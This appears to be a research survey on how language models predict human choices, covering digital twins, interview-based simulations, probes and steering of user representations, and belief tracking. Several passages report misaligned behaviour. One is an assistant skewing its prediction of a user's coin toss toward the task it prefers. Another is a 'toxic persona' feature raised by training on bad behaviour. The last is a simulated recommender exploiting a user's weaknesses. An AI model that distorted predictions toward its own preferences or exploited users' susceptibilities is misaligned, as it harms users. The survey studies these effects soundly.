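In Pilli and Nallur's experiment, the model played the participant, so its answers were both its own choices and predictions about someone else. When a model chooses only for itself, a human-like bias may come from imitating people, but it can also have other causes.

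The product choices that Sun and colleagues gave to 12 models show one way to tell. In the theory they tested, people first categorize a purchase as a treat or a chore by comparing it with past purchases. The category then sets the weights α_Q and α_P that they give to quality and price, and they buy the premium product if

α_Q × (difference in quality) > α_P × (difference in price)

Suppose a fancy jam scores 20 points higher in quality than a plain one and costs $4 more. If a shopper values each point at $0.15, the extra quality is worth $3 to her and she buys the plain jam. Thinking of jam as a treat might raise the value of a point to $0.25, so that the extra quality is worth $5 and she buys the fancy one. Adding a fixed bonus of $2 for anything fancy would lead to the same purchase. Raising the fancy jam's quality by another 10 points would distinguish the two explanations, because it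 adds $2.50 to the jam's value if she cares more about quality but only $1.50 if she applies a fixed bonus.

Both weights changed as predicted in 26 percent of model and cue pairings, barely above the 25 percent expected if each weight had moved up or down at random. The models did respond to price and quality, however. Doubling the premium price always made them less likely to pay it, by 15 points on average, and doubling the quality ratio raised their premium choices by 44 points.

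The evidence is better for the first step of the theory, categorizing the purchase. After seeing eight example purchases, a model chose premium products in a neutral problem 49 percent of the time if all eight were chores and 74 percent if all were treats. Cues also affected products that could be either more than clear cases such as dish soap or watercolour paints. The models thus seem to categorize purchases roughly as the theory says people do, but then act on the category differently. The comparison with people is indirect, because no people answered the same questions.

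These experiments include the newest systems tested in the research described here, such as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both reasoned before answering, but cues still affected them more than they affected the largest Qwen 3 model. Sun and colleagues could not measure how these two models weighed price and quality, because the developers do not provide the necessary probabilities. Switching on reasoning did not reduce the effect of the cues in any of four smaller Qwen models, and it increased the effect in two. Reasoning may remove a bias from choices about gambles because a model can calculate their expected value, whereas there is no formula for how much a better jam is worth.

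Sun and colleagues propose, as one explanation, that the model infers what the user wants. A user who says she has just earned a small reward would probably enjoy the fancy jam more, so it may be sensible for an assistant to pick it for her. The choice would then reflect an inference about her preferences, and calling it a bias would be misleading.

### Copying what people do

Models also copy behaviour described to them. In *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026), Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. They said that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas and so on. These choices don't show that people like Tenits more, because anyone would take the larger amount. The models then chose between a sure 10 units of one currency and a coin toss between 10 Tenits and 10 Tanas. They took the sure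 option more often when it was in Tenits, and whenever GPT-4o explained its choice, it stated that people preferred Tenits. The effect was about as large as in another experiment where people had chosen smaller amounts of one currency over larger amounts of the other, which does show a preference.

The prompt's wording partly encouraged this mistake. It said that people "tend to treat them differently" before listing the choices, so a reader could reasonably conclude that people favoured one of the currencies.

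In a further experiment, models read reports of how people had responded to coin tosses that could win $6 or lose various amounts. The people described were either loss averse or keener on the gambles than the odds justified. When the models then chose for themselves, GPT-4o weighed losses about 1.26 times as heavily as gains after reading about loss-averse people and 1.07 times after reading about the others. For Qwen the figures were 1.74 and 0.94. The results were almost the same whether the report described 10,583 people or 43.

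Yechiam and Tarabeih then replaced the invented reports with abstracts of real meta-analyses, which describe loss aversion as a bias and estimate its strength. Without any abstract, GPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. This ratio rose to 1.79 after an abstract that reported 1.96 for people, and was 1.04 after one that reported 1.07. Qwen's ratio moved in the same direction but much less. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies, because models copy the behaviour and ignore its description as a bias.

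In this last experiment, they told the models to answer using only the information provided, which described only how people behave, so the results could be read differently. A model that took this as a request to choose like the people the abstract described would have followed the instruction correctly. The experiments also put the reports directly into the prompt, so they do not show how strongly a few papers among billions of training documents would affect a model.

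GPT-4o's errors with gambles seem to have had little to do with ignorance of how people choose. It adjusted the strength of its loss aversion to match a description of how people behave, but calculated expected values when it was asked about the choices13k participants without such a description.

### What a bias in the model says about people

Some biases of language models have little to do with people. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three models from 2024 picked the first answer to opinion questions 77 to 79 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent by chance. The paper attributes this kind of bias to how developers train the models.

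They also looked inside the two open models for patterns of activity that accompany biased reasoning. They gave the models pairs of prompts, one recommending a mental shortcut and one warning against it, and a probe distinguished the two with 97.8 percent accuracy. Subtracting the corresponding pattern during processing reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent, which shows that the pattern influences the model's choices. But the probe may have detected advice for or against a shortcut rather than a belief that people use it.

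A model can also show a human bias more strongly than people do. In the newsvendor problem, a shopkeeper orders stock before she knows the demand. If a newspaper costs $1 and sells for $4, and unsold copies are worthless, she should order enough to meet demand 75 percent of the time. If demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100 copies, she should order 75, but people tend to order closer to the average of 50. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, report that GPT-4 departed from the best order by up to 70 percent more than people do, and that such biases persisted even when the prompt contained the correct formula. GPT-4o's orders were nearly optimal. As predictions of a shopkeeper's choices, GPT-4's orders would overstate her bias and GPT-4o's would understate it.

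A model's own biases are poor evidence of what it has learned about people. GPT-4o's answers were almost equally rational when it chose gambles itself (a correlation of 0.90 with expected value) and when it predicted what others would choose (0.94), so it may use the same calculation for both. But it also produced more human-like choices when the question was about monkeys, and it became more loss averse when told that people are loss averse. Researchers testing whether a model can predict loss aversion therefore have to leave descriptions of people's behaviour out of the question.

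## Predicting one particular person rather than the average

A model that accurately predicts how many people will take a gamble may still be unable to predict whether Alice will. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments involving 105,165 Americans. Its predictions of the 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, which equalled or beat human forecasters. Each effect is a difference between groups, so the model's errors about individuals can cancel out, which can't happen when it predicts a single person.

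### One hundred lunches

Suppose 100 people eat at Alice's canteen, and today 70 take a doughnut and 30 take a salad. The table compares three ways of predicting what each person takes.

| Method | Doughnuts predicted | Correct predictions | Salad eaters identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a doughnut for everyone | 100 | 70 | 0 of 30 |
| Predict at random, with a 70 percent chance of a doughnut | About 70 | About 58 | About 9 of 30 |
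| Use some knowledge of each person | 60 | 70 | 20 of 30 |

The first method, the *majority baseline*, is right 70 percent of the time but makes the same prediction for everyone. The second predicts the total correctly but is less accurate for individuals. The third is no more accurate than the first, but half of the 40 people it predicts will eat salad do, compared with 30 percent of all customers.

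Accuracy alone does not distinguish the first method from the third, so some researchers use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With two options, the MCC is the correlation between predictions and choices when one option is coded as 0 (here, the doughnut) and the other as 1 (the salad). In this example, a method that ignores who the person is scores 0, and the third method scores 0.36.

The example also shows why simulated people can vary less than real ones. If a model's only information is that 70 percent of customers take doughnuts, its best guess for each customer is a doughnut, so no one in its simulated canteen takes salad. Similarly, if a model's information correlates at 0.2 with people's answers on a scale, the predictions with the smallest squared error vary only a fifth as much as the answers do. This narrow spread is reasonable in forecasts about individuals but misleading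 in a simulated population.

### Interviews with a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how much a long interview helps a model predict one person's responses. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of attitudes, and a test of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript in a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate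 that person.

The project became known for its early finding that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as people reproduced their own two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives about 70 percent for simulations that had only demographic labels, and attributes the 15-point difference to the interview. Park and colleagues have since repeated the tests with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows its accuracy on 150 survey questions. The last two columns, calculated from these figures, show that accuracy relative to people's own consistency and as a share of the distance from the majority baseline to that consistency.

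| Information about the person | Accuracy | Relative to own consistency | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the commonest answer) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic labels | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

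Reaching a relative accuracy of 75 percent therefore requires no knowledge of the individual, and demographic labels barely raise it. The interview raises it much more, but closes only half of the remaining gap.

People's own consistency is a useful benchmark for how well a model predicts their choices, though not a strict upper limit. If Alice takes a doughnut on a random four days out of five, her choices on two different days match 68 percent of the time, but a model that always predicts a doughnut is right 80 percent of the time.

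Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with questions in the interview. For the remaining questions, participants had stated the answer in the interview about one time in ten, and it could be inferred from what they said about four times in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The model seems to use such facts more than a person's way of speaking, because its accuracy was 68.7 percent with bullet-point summaries of the interviews. A few facts were enough, since accuracy was still 67.1 percent with a random fifth of each transcript.

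Predicting a person's answers this well doesn't require a model of how the person thinks. A set of decision trees that learned from other participants which survey answers tend to go together reached 72.6 percent, about the same as Claude with both the interview and the survey. Unlike the trees, Claude needed no training on other participants' answers to the target questions. A smaller open model that had such training reached 75.2 percent with the interviews and surveys, but only 62.2 percent with demographic labels.

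Three of the researchers later founded a company that sells simulations of people, and another holds shares in it. The team designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company was founded, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Digital twins and new questions

A *digital twin* is a language model that answers questions as one real person, using data about that person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for building and testing such twins. 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and purchases, which took each person about two and a half hours. The researchers withheld each person's answers to a pricing study and 16 classic experiments on heuristics and biases, and had the twins predict them.

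The twins were 71.7 percent accurate, compared with 81.7 percent for the participants' own repeated answers and 59.2 percent for random guessing. Relative to the participants' repeated answers, the twins scored 88 percent and guessing scored 72 percent. The twins' answers also varied too little. In one problem, a vaccine with a 5 percent risk of death protects against a flu that kills 10 percent of the people who catch it. About 45 percent of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4 percent of the twins did. In a version of the Allais paradox, participants split between two gambles, while every twin chose the safer one.

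Toubia and colleagues did not compare the twins with simulations that had only demographic labels, but many of the same researchers did so in a larger test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

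| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic labels | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the distance between the person's answer and the twin's, measured as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. Because wrong answers can get partial credit, even random answers score fairly well. By this measure, twins given hundreds of a person's answers were no more accurate than twins given 14 demographic labels.

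Full profiles did improve the correlation between predicted and actual answers, which Peng and colleagues computed across people for each question. To show how correlation can improve while average error stays the same, they use the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A model might predict 3 for both from demographic labels, and 3 and 5 from full profiles. Both pairs of predictions are off by 1 on average, but only the second shows which person feels less in control. Even so, a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation between people.

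The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed on average by 0.132 from those of a simulation given only the person's demographic labels, by 0.175 from the model's answers with no profile, and by 0.252 from the person's own answers. The last figure slightly overstates the twins' error, because people sometimes change their minds in ways no model could predict. When these participants answered Toubia and colleagues' questions twice, their two answers differed by about 0.18.

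The twin population's average answers were also inaccurate, typically missing the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten people would be about as informative as using the twins' average.

Using other models did not help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the dataset, and the highest average correlation from any setting was 0.232. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, possibly because Centaur is based on an older language model. A summary a tenth as long as the full profile worked about as well.

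### Why the two projects disagree

Park and colleagues repeated some of Peng and colleagues' tests with their own participants. A simulation given only demographic labels matched the answer of a model with no information about the person 75 percent of the time, and matched the person's own answer 61 percent of the time. When the simulation had the person's interview and survey answers, agreement with the uninformed model fell to 64 percent and agreement with the person rose to 73 percent. Personal data can therefore move a model away from its default answers.

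The projects asked different kinds of questions, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. Park and colleagues predicted attitudes from interviews about a person's life and views and from the person's answers to other questions in the same survey. Peng and colleagues predicted reactions to new material, often on topics that the person's profile did not cover. Personal data did not improve predictions in Park and colleagues' economic games, which were also unlike the interview and survey. A better model may explain some of the remaining difference, though Peng and colleagues gained little from changing models.

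### Reactions to social media posts

In a third project, *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of everyday behaviour. They asked 1,511 people in Serbia how they would react to 56 posts about politics or entertainment. People could like or dislike a post, comment on it, share it or do nothing. The researchers then gave 27 language models a profile of each person and had the models predict that person's reactions.

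The models' predictions were 70.7 percent accurate, with each of the five possible reactions counted separately. Only 2.8 percent of responses included a share, so predicting that nobody shares anything is right 97.2 percent of the time. Predicting that all five reactions are absent scores 79.3 percent, which is higher than the models' accuracy. No real response could match that prediction, because "no reaction" is one of the five. But the published frequencies imply that predicting only a like for every person and post would score about 77 percent, which is also higher than the models' accuracy.

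Adding attitudes, personality and habits to a profile of age, gender, education, employment and region raised accuracy only slightly, from 69.6 to 71.5 percent.

In a second test, four of the models only had to predict whether a person would like or dislike a post. GPT-5.2 was right 67.0 percent of the time, less than the 69.7 percent it would have scored by always predicting a like. But its MCC was 0.29, so unlike that baseline, it could distinguish likes from dislikes to some extent. When it predicted a dislike, it was right 46.7 percent of the time, although only 30.3 percent of all reactions were dislikes. A simple classifier based on the words in the profile and the post did better, with an MCC of 0.36, but it had the advantage of training on the participants' reactions to other posts.

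GPT-5.2 could have earned a positive MCC in this test without telling people apart. If nearly everyone likes one post and few like another, a model can score above zero by recognizing the popular post. The profile did matter, because models without one were right only about half the time. But for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two best models, a full profile improved accuracy by less than 0.1 points over basic demographic labels. They may have used the profile mainly to infer what kind of population to imitate.

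### Judging personality from what people say

Personality should be easier to predict, since people reveal some of it whenever they talk about themselves. Bojić and colleagues cite a study by Peters and Matz in which GPT-4 inferred the Big Five traits from Facebook posts about as accurately as models trained for the task, though its accuracy varied with users' age and gender. In another study they cite, by Derner and colleagues, ChatGPT matched human raters on short texts but judged people too favourably.

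Some traits are easier to infer than others. Global Times' *SPbU scientists test how accurately AI can create psychological profile of person* (2026) describes a study at St Petersburg State University in which 645 people answered a standard interview and took tests of 38 traits, values and attitudes. Five language models read the interviews and predicted the test answers. They predicted extraversion relatively well, but anxiety, the pursuit of pleasure and views on fairness less well. The researchers found that the models did better on characteristics that show clearly in speech and self-description. The report gives no accuracy figures, so it is evidence only of which traits were easier to predict.

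High correlations can also overstate how well a model predicts an individual's personality. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between people's Big Five scores and the predictions of simulations given only demographic labels. But Peng and colleagues point out that they calculate this correlation across the questions for each participant, not across people. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. In Toubia and colleagues' data, the averages on a scale from 1 to 5 are 4.0 for agreeableness and 2.7 for neuroticism. A model can use this pattern alone to predict that a particular person will score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism.

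On the same 5-point scale, simulations with demographic labels missed by 0.65 on average, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. Using the interview reduced the error to 0.57, and using the interview and survey together reduced it to 0.47. People's own scores differed by 0.30 after two weeks. The interview added information about individuals, but less than the rise in correlation from 0.73 to 0.83 might suggest.

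### When a profile becomes a stereotype

When a model simulates people from demographic labels, it can make those people's opinions too consistent. In Park and colleagues' data, the average absolute correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 for real people but 0.57 in simulations with demographic labels. The simulated liberals therefore held liberal opinions on more subjects than real liberals do. Bojić and colleagues cite a study which found that models were 9.7 percent less accurate for unusual combinations, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending, and often gave the group's typical opinion instead.

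The interview and survey answers reduced the correlation with ideology to 0.38, closing 60 percent of the gap. They also raised the spread of simulated answers from 70 to 87 percent of the real spread. When the interview contains an unusual opinion, a model can use that opinion instead of inferring one from the person's party.

Personal data help most when they bear directly on the question. In Bojić and colleagues' like-or-dislike test, accuracy on political posts was 61.9 percent when the survey had covered the post's topic and 58.7 percent when it had not. For entertainment posts, the difference was only 1.3 points. The benefit is small, but one would expect it to be larger for politics, since two people of the same age and education can easily have opposite views of the government. Without a relevant fact, the model has to rely on what is typical of people in general or of the person's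 group. This may work better for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people who were better educated, richer or politically moderate.

Giving a model relevant facts about a person does not guarantee a better prediction, because the model may not apply them correctly to a new choice. Peng and colleagues prompted their twins with profiles that included results from tests of impatience, loss aversion and other biases, yet the twins still tended to be more rational and better informed than the people they represented. The twins failed to reproduce a default effect (the tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a new experiment, but showed a strong one in a well-known experiment that their training text may have described.

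The same difficulty appears in Park and colleagues' economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, their simulations missed people's choices by 0.27 when given demographic labels and by 0.29 when given the interview and survey. Guessing the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 after two weeks. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people understand themselves and what they value, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. In terms of the four grades of detail, an interview gives a model better value labels but not necessarily a better account of how the person decides.

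One proposal is to give the model records of what people do as well as interviews with them. The proposal cites earlier work in which a record of one person's everyday computer use helped a model predict her later behaviour. For Alice, the model would be given both her canteen receipts and an interview in which she says she wants to eat more salad.

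## What a chat assistant represents about its user

A chat assistant can infer things about Alice without her receipts or an interview. If she mentions her pension while asking where to eat, it may recommend cheaper restaurants. In the other cases, researchers judge a model of people by its outputs, but they can also look inside a network. As a language model processes a conversation, it computes thousands of numbers at each layer. These numbers, called its internal activity, may contain information about the user.

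### Probes and steering

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as the user's age or gender, from this activity. To train a probe for gender, researchers label conversations by the user's gender, run the network on each one and record its activity h at one layer. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

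P(female) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels but doesn't change the network. Suppose h has only two numbers, 2 and 1, the weights are 1 and −1, and b is 0. The total is 1, so the probe gives a 73 percent chance that the user is a woman.

An accurate probe does not show that the network uses the property, because the activity also contains traces of the words in the conversation. To test whether it does, researchers add a direction to the activity while the network is writing its answer, which they call *steering*:

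h′ = h + αw

Here α sets the strength of the change. With α = −1, the two numbers become 1 and 2, and the probe's estimate falls to 27 percent. The later layers then use the altered activity. If the answer changes to one the model would give a man, those layers respond to this direction. A large enough change in any direction can disturb the answer, so a good test also includes changes of the same size in random directions.

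### The dashboard

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. This produced 2,900 to 4,500 conversations for each attribute.

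Each attribute has two probes, both trained on the model's internal activity. The *reading probe* uses the activity after an extra prompt that asks the model about the user. The *control probe* uses the activity at the end of the user's message, and supplies the direction for steering. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) later predicted the same labels from the words and letter sequences in the conversations, without a language model. The table compares its accuracy with that of the two probes.

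| Attribute | Always the commonest label | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% |

The wording alone revealed the attribute about as well as the network's activity did, because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the users' messages to reveal it. Some of the clues were habits of the model playing the user. When Garg trained the word-based classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent. The probes' high accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model represents these attributes.

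Other probes do pass this kind of test. Garg cites probes that other researchers trained to tell true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger. On Spanish–English translations, these probes were 97 percent accurate, while a classifier trained on the wording of the number statements did no better than chance.

Steering is better evidence of what a model represents about its user, but Garg did not test it. Chen, Wu and colleagues used the control probes to change the chatbot's behaviour. They also built a dashboard that showed the four estimates beside the chat and let the user alter them. The nineteen people who tried it liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. The steering results show that these directions affect the chatbot's answers, but a direction learned from role-played conversations may also capture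 typical topics and ways of writing. Steering could then change an answer by making the model treat the conversation as more like a schoolchild's, even if the model has no separate estimate of the user's age.

All four attributes are coarse. "Older woman with a college degree" describes Alice in less detail than a value label because it omits whether she likes doughnuts. The experimenters also chose the attributes in advance. They did not label the conversations by how steeply the user discounts the future, so no probe could have found that information even if the network contained it.

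### Ordinary conversations

Other researchers have also relied on users who state their demographic traits. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) describes 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users disclosed their gender, race and class. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on users' introductions, and the probes reached 100 percent accuracy within the first half of each network's layers. The researchers added a "no information" label for introductions without demographic details, so that a probe did not have to assign a group without evidence.

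Such probes may detect a stated attribute but not one that the model has to infer. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested this on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts, mostly for training. Their 13 attributes included less obvious ones, such as the user's trust in AI, style of interaction and interest in the truth.

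Nobody knew the real users' attributes, so Holmov and colleagues asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user and treated its answers as its beliefs. They varied the wording and the order of the options and averaged the results. Their probes therefore measure the model's beliefs about the user, which may be wrong.

The probes' scores are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every label equal weight and is 1 for perfect predictions. Probes trained on stated attributes scored 0.98 or 0.99 when users stated them, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on ordinary conversations. Probes trained on ordinary conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same test. The comparison favours the second group, because they were trained on the kind of label the test used. Even so, the first group's large drop shows that finding "I'm a woman" in a network's activity is different from finding its guess about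 someone who has not mentioned her gender.

Holmov and colleagues also trained a small interface for changing these guesses. They ran two copies of the same model. One read the conversation, and the other saw only a question about the user. A matrix A compressed the first copy's activity from 4,096 numbers to 128, and a matrix B added the result to the second copy's activity:

v = Ah, then h′ = h + Bv

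Training adjusted A and B until the second copy's answers nearly matched those the model gave after reading the conversation. The 128 numbers then had to contain what the model needed to answer questions about the user. To change the inferred gender from male to female, the researchers subtracted the average v for male from the average v for female and added the difference through B.

In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the model's answer about the chosen attribute in 78 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for steering the original activity and 13 percent for a random change. It also changed 37 percent of the answers about the other attributes. The model may infer attributes from each other, so that changing its estimate of the user's income also changes its estimate of her education. The direction may also be imprecise. In either case, the experiment does not isolate a single belief about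 the user.

The changes also affected ordinary answers, such as which film the model recommended. When the researchers changed the user's inferred intent, they also changed how likely the model was to answer the same harmful request. These results are more informative than a correct label because they show that what the model infers about a person can affect its decisions.

Of these attributes, trust in AI comes closest to measuring susceptibility. It might help predict whether Alice will follow a recommendation, but a label such as "high trust" does not show how much a confident tone would influence her.

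### Methods without preset labels

Alternatively, researchers can train a second language model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the first model's internal activity. *LatentQA* (2024) introduced this method for open-ended questions. A researcher could ask what the assistant assumes about its user Alice instead of choosing from a list of ages.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used decoders to read an assistant's beliefs about its user. They describe the risk that an assistant infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces her unfounded fears. They report that their decoder gives better answers than questioning the assistant directly, and that it works in new contexts. However, a decoder also learns a lot about people from its own training, so its answers might include guesses that the assistant never made. Researchers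 can test for this by editing the assistant's activity and checking whether the decoder's answers match the assistant's resulting behaviour. Choi and colleagues report that they do.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) makes the decoder's answers easier to inspect. An encoder reduces the activity to a short list of concepts, and the decoder receives only this list. The method recovered user attributes and outperformed both direct questions and LatentQA on the tasks tested. But the decoder's final training used questions and answers about a model's beliefs, so people still influenced what it learned to identify.

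Sparse autoencoders need no labels for training. *Position* (2025) recommends them for discovering concepts that researchers did not know to look for. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites earlier work that used them to find thousands of interpretable features, including emotional, social and moral ones. However, a feature for dishonesty could respond to a story character's dishonesty as well as the user's. Researchers still have to find out whose dishonesty it represents and whether the model uses it when answering the user.

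### A user's emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the stories. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text, which left one direction in the model's activity for each emotion.

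These directions responded when users implied an emotion without naming it, such as when someone said their dog had died that morning. They also responded to differences in meaning between nearly identical messages. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams. Activity along the emotion directions changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

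Sofroniew and colleagues measured the activity just before Claude's reply, so it could reflect the emotion of the reply as well as the user's. The "loving" direction was active in all 12 of their example messages, including one about a break-in. They connect this to Claude's tendency to answer with empathy. *Functional Emotion Without Character* reports that Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker, who is the user when Claude is replying.

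Each of these directions reflects the emotion that matters at that point in the text, not a continuous record of one person's mood, though the network can draw on its activity from earlier messages. Steering with the directions also changed which tasks Claude itself preferred. For example, the "hostile" direction lowered a task's rating by an average of 303 points on the Elo scale used in chess. The test did not examine how Claude predicts a user's choices.

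### Keeping track of what people believe

To predict what someone will do, a model may need to know what that person believes, even when the belief is false. Psychologists call the ability to infer other people's mental states *theory of mind*. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model infers the characters' beliefs in short stories with two characters.

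Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Both containers are opaque, and neither character sees what the other does. A model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains. Prakash and colleagues examined Llama-3-70B on 80 stories for which it had answered correctly.

The researchers found that the model marks each character, container and drink by the order in which it appears. When asked about Carla and her cup, the model arrives at a marker for "second drink" and then retrieves the drink with that marker. To test this, they copied the model's activity on another story into its processing of the first one. In the other story, Carla appears first and fills her cup with tea.

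Copying the activity from a layer after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so it had already retrieved the drink by then. Copying it from a layer between 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer". That is wrong for both stories, but it would be expected if the copied activity contained the marker for "first drink" and the model then looked up the first drink in the original story. Unlike the steering experiments, which show that a network responds to a change, this experiment identifies a step in how the network works out the answer.

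If the story includes a sentence stating that Bob can see Carla, the model uses another marker to look up what Carla did and add it to Bob's beliefs. The researchers found similar mechanisms in two other models and a second set of stories. This is a very simple model of part of a person's thinking, in which people believe what they have seen. It leaves out forgetting and wishful thinking. The stories also give the model all the information it needs, whereas a user rarely lists what she has and hasn't seen.

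### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a network trained on text would represent people's goals and beliefs because modeling the people in a story or forum discussion helps to predict the text. In one example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. The model invents a secret motive for David, who wants the job himself and gives Linda a lukewarm reference.

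According to this account, a model learns to simulate many such characters, or *personas*, before it becomes an assistant. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. As evidence, Marks and colleagues cite a study in which training GPT-4o on narrow kinds of bad behaviour increased the activity of a "toxic persona" feature, which was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Marks and colleagues warn that features reused from earlier training may be the easiest to interpret, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

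The proposal makes it plausible that an assistant can also represent its user in detail, since the user is another speaker in the same text. But it is mainly about the Assistant, and it does not imply that the model builds a detailed psychological portrait of each user. Finding Alice's real motive is also harder than inventing a believable one for David, because any plausible motive will do for a fictional character, and a short conversation may provide little evidence about Alice.

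One of their experiments suggests that training a model to be an assistant can distort its predictions of what a user will write. A user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they would give it a dice problem if a coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It gave "heads" a probability of 88 percent and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, it tended to predict the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each result about 50 percent. A similar effect on predictions of what Alice will order would make her choices look more like the ones the assistant would like her to make. However, a coin toss isn't a choice, and assistants rarely have to complete a user's message.

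## A recommender that knows a user's preferences or weaknesses

Video sites often train their recommenders to get Alice to watch the videos they suggest, by rewarding them when she does. A recommender can earn that reward by finding a video she will enjoy or one she will struggle to turn off. A chat assistant's guesses about Alice can also change its answers, but few developers train an assistant to make her pick a particular option.

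### A simulated video site

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that can do either. Every day it picks one of 1,000 randomly generated videos for a user. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe features that matter to her preferences, such as genre and storyline. Five more describe features that exploit weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The user has ten matching numbers, for what she enjoys and for how susceptible she is to each trick. The probability that she watches a video to the end is

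P(full watch) = exp(−d_R² − d_p²)

Here d_R is the distance between the video's numbers and hers on the preference features, and d_p is the distance on the weakness features. Her benefit from watching is 10 − 100 × d_R², which does not depend on her weaknesses. A benefit of zero means she would have done equally well spending the time on something else, so a video is worth watching only if d_R² is below 0.1.

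Suppose the site has two videos to offer a user, Alice. The last column is the benefit of each video multiplied by the chance that she finishes it. An unfinished video counts as zero.

| Video | d_R² | d_p² | Watched in full | Benefit if watched | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 52% | +5 | +2.6 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 70% | −20 | −14.1 |

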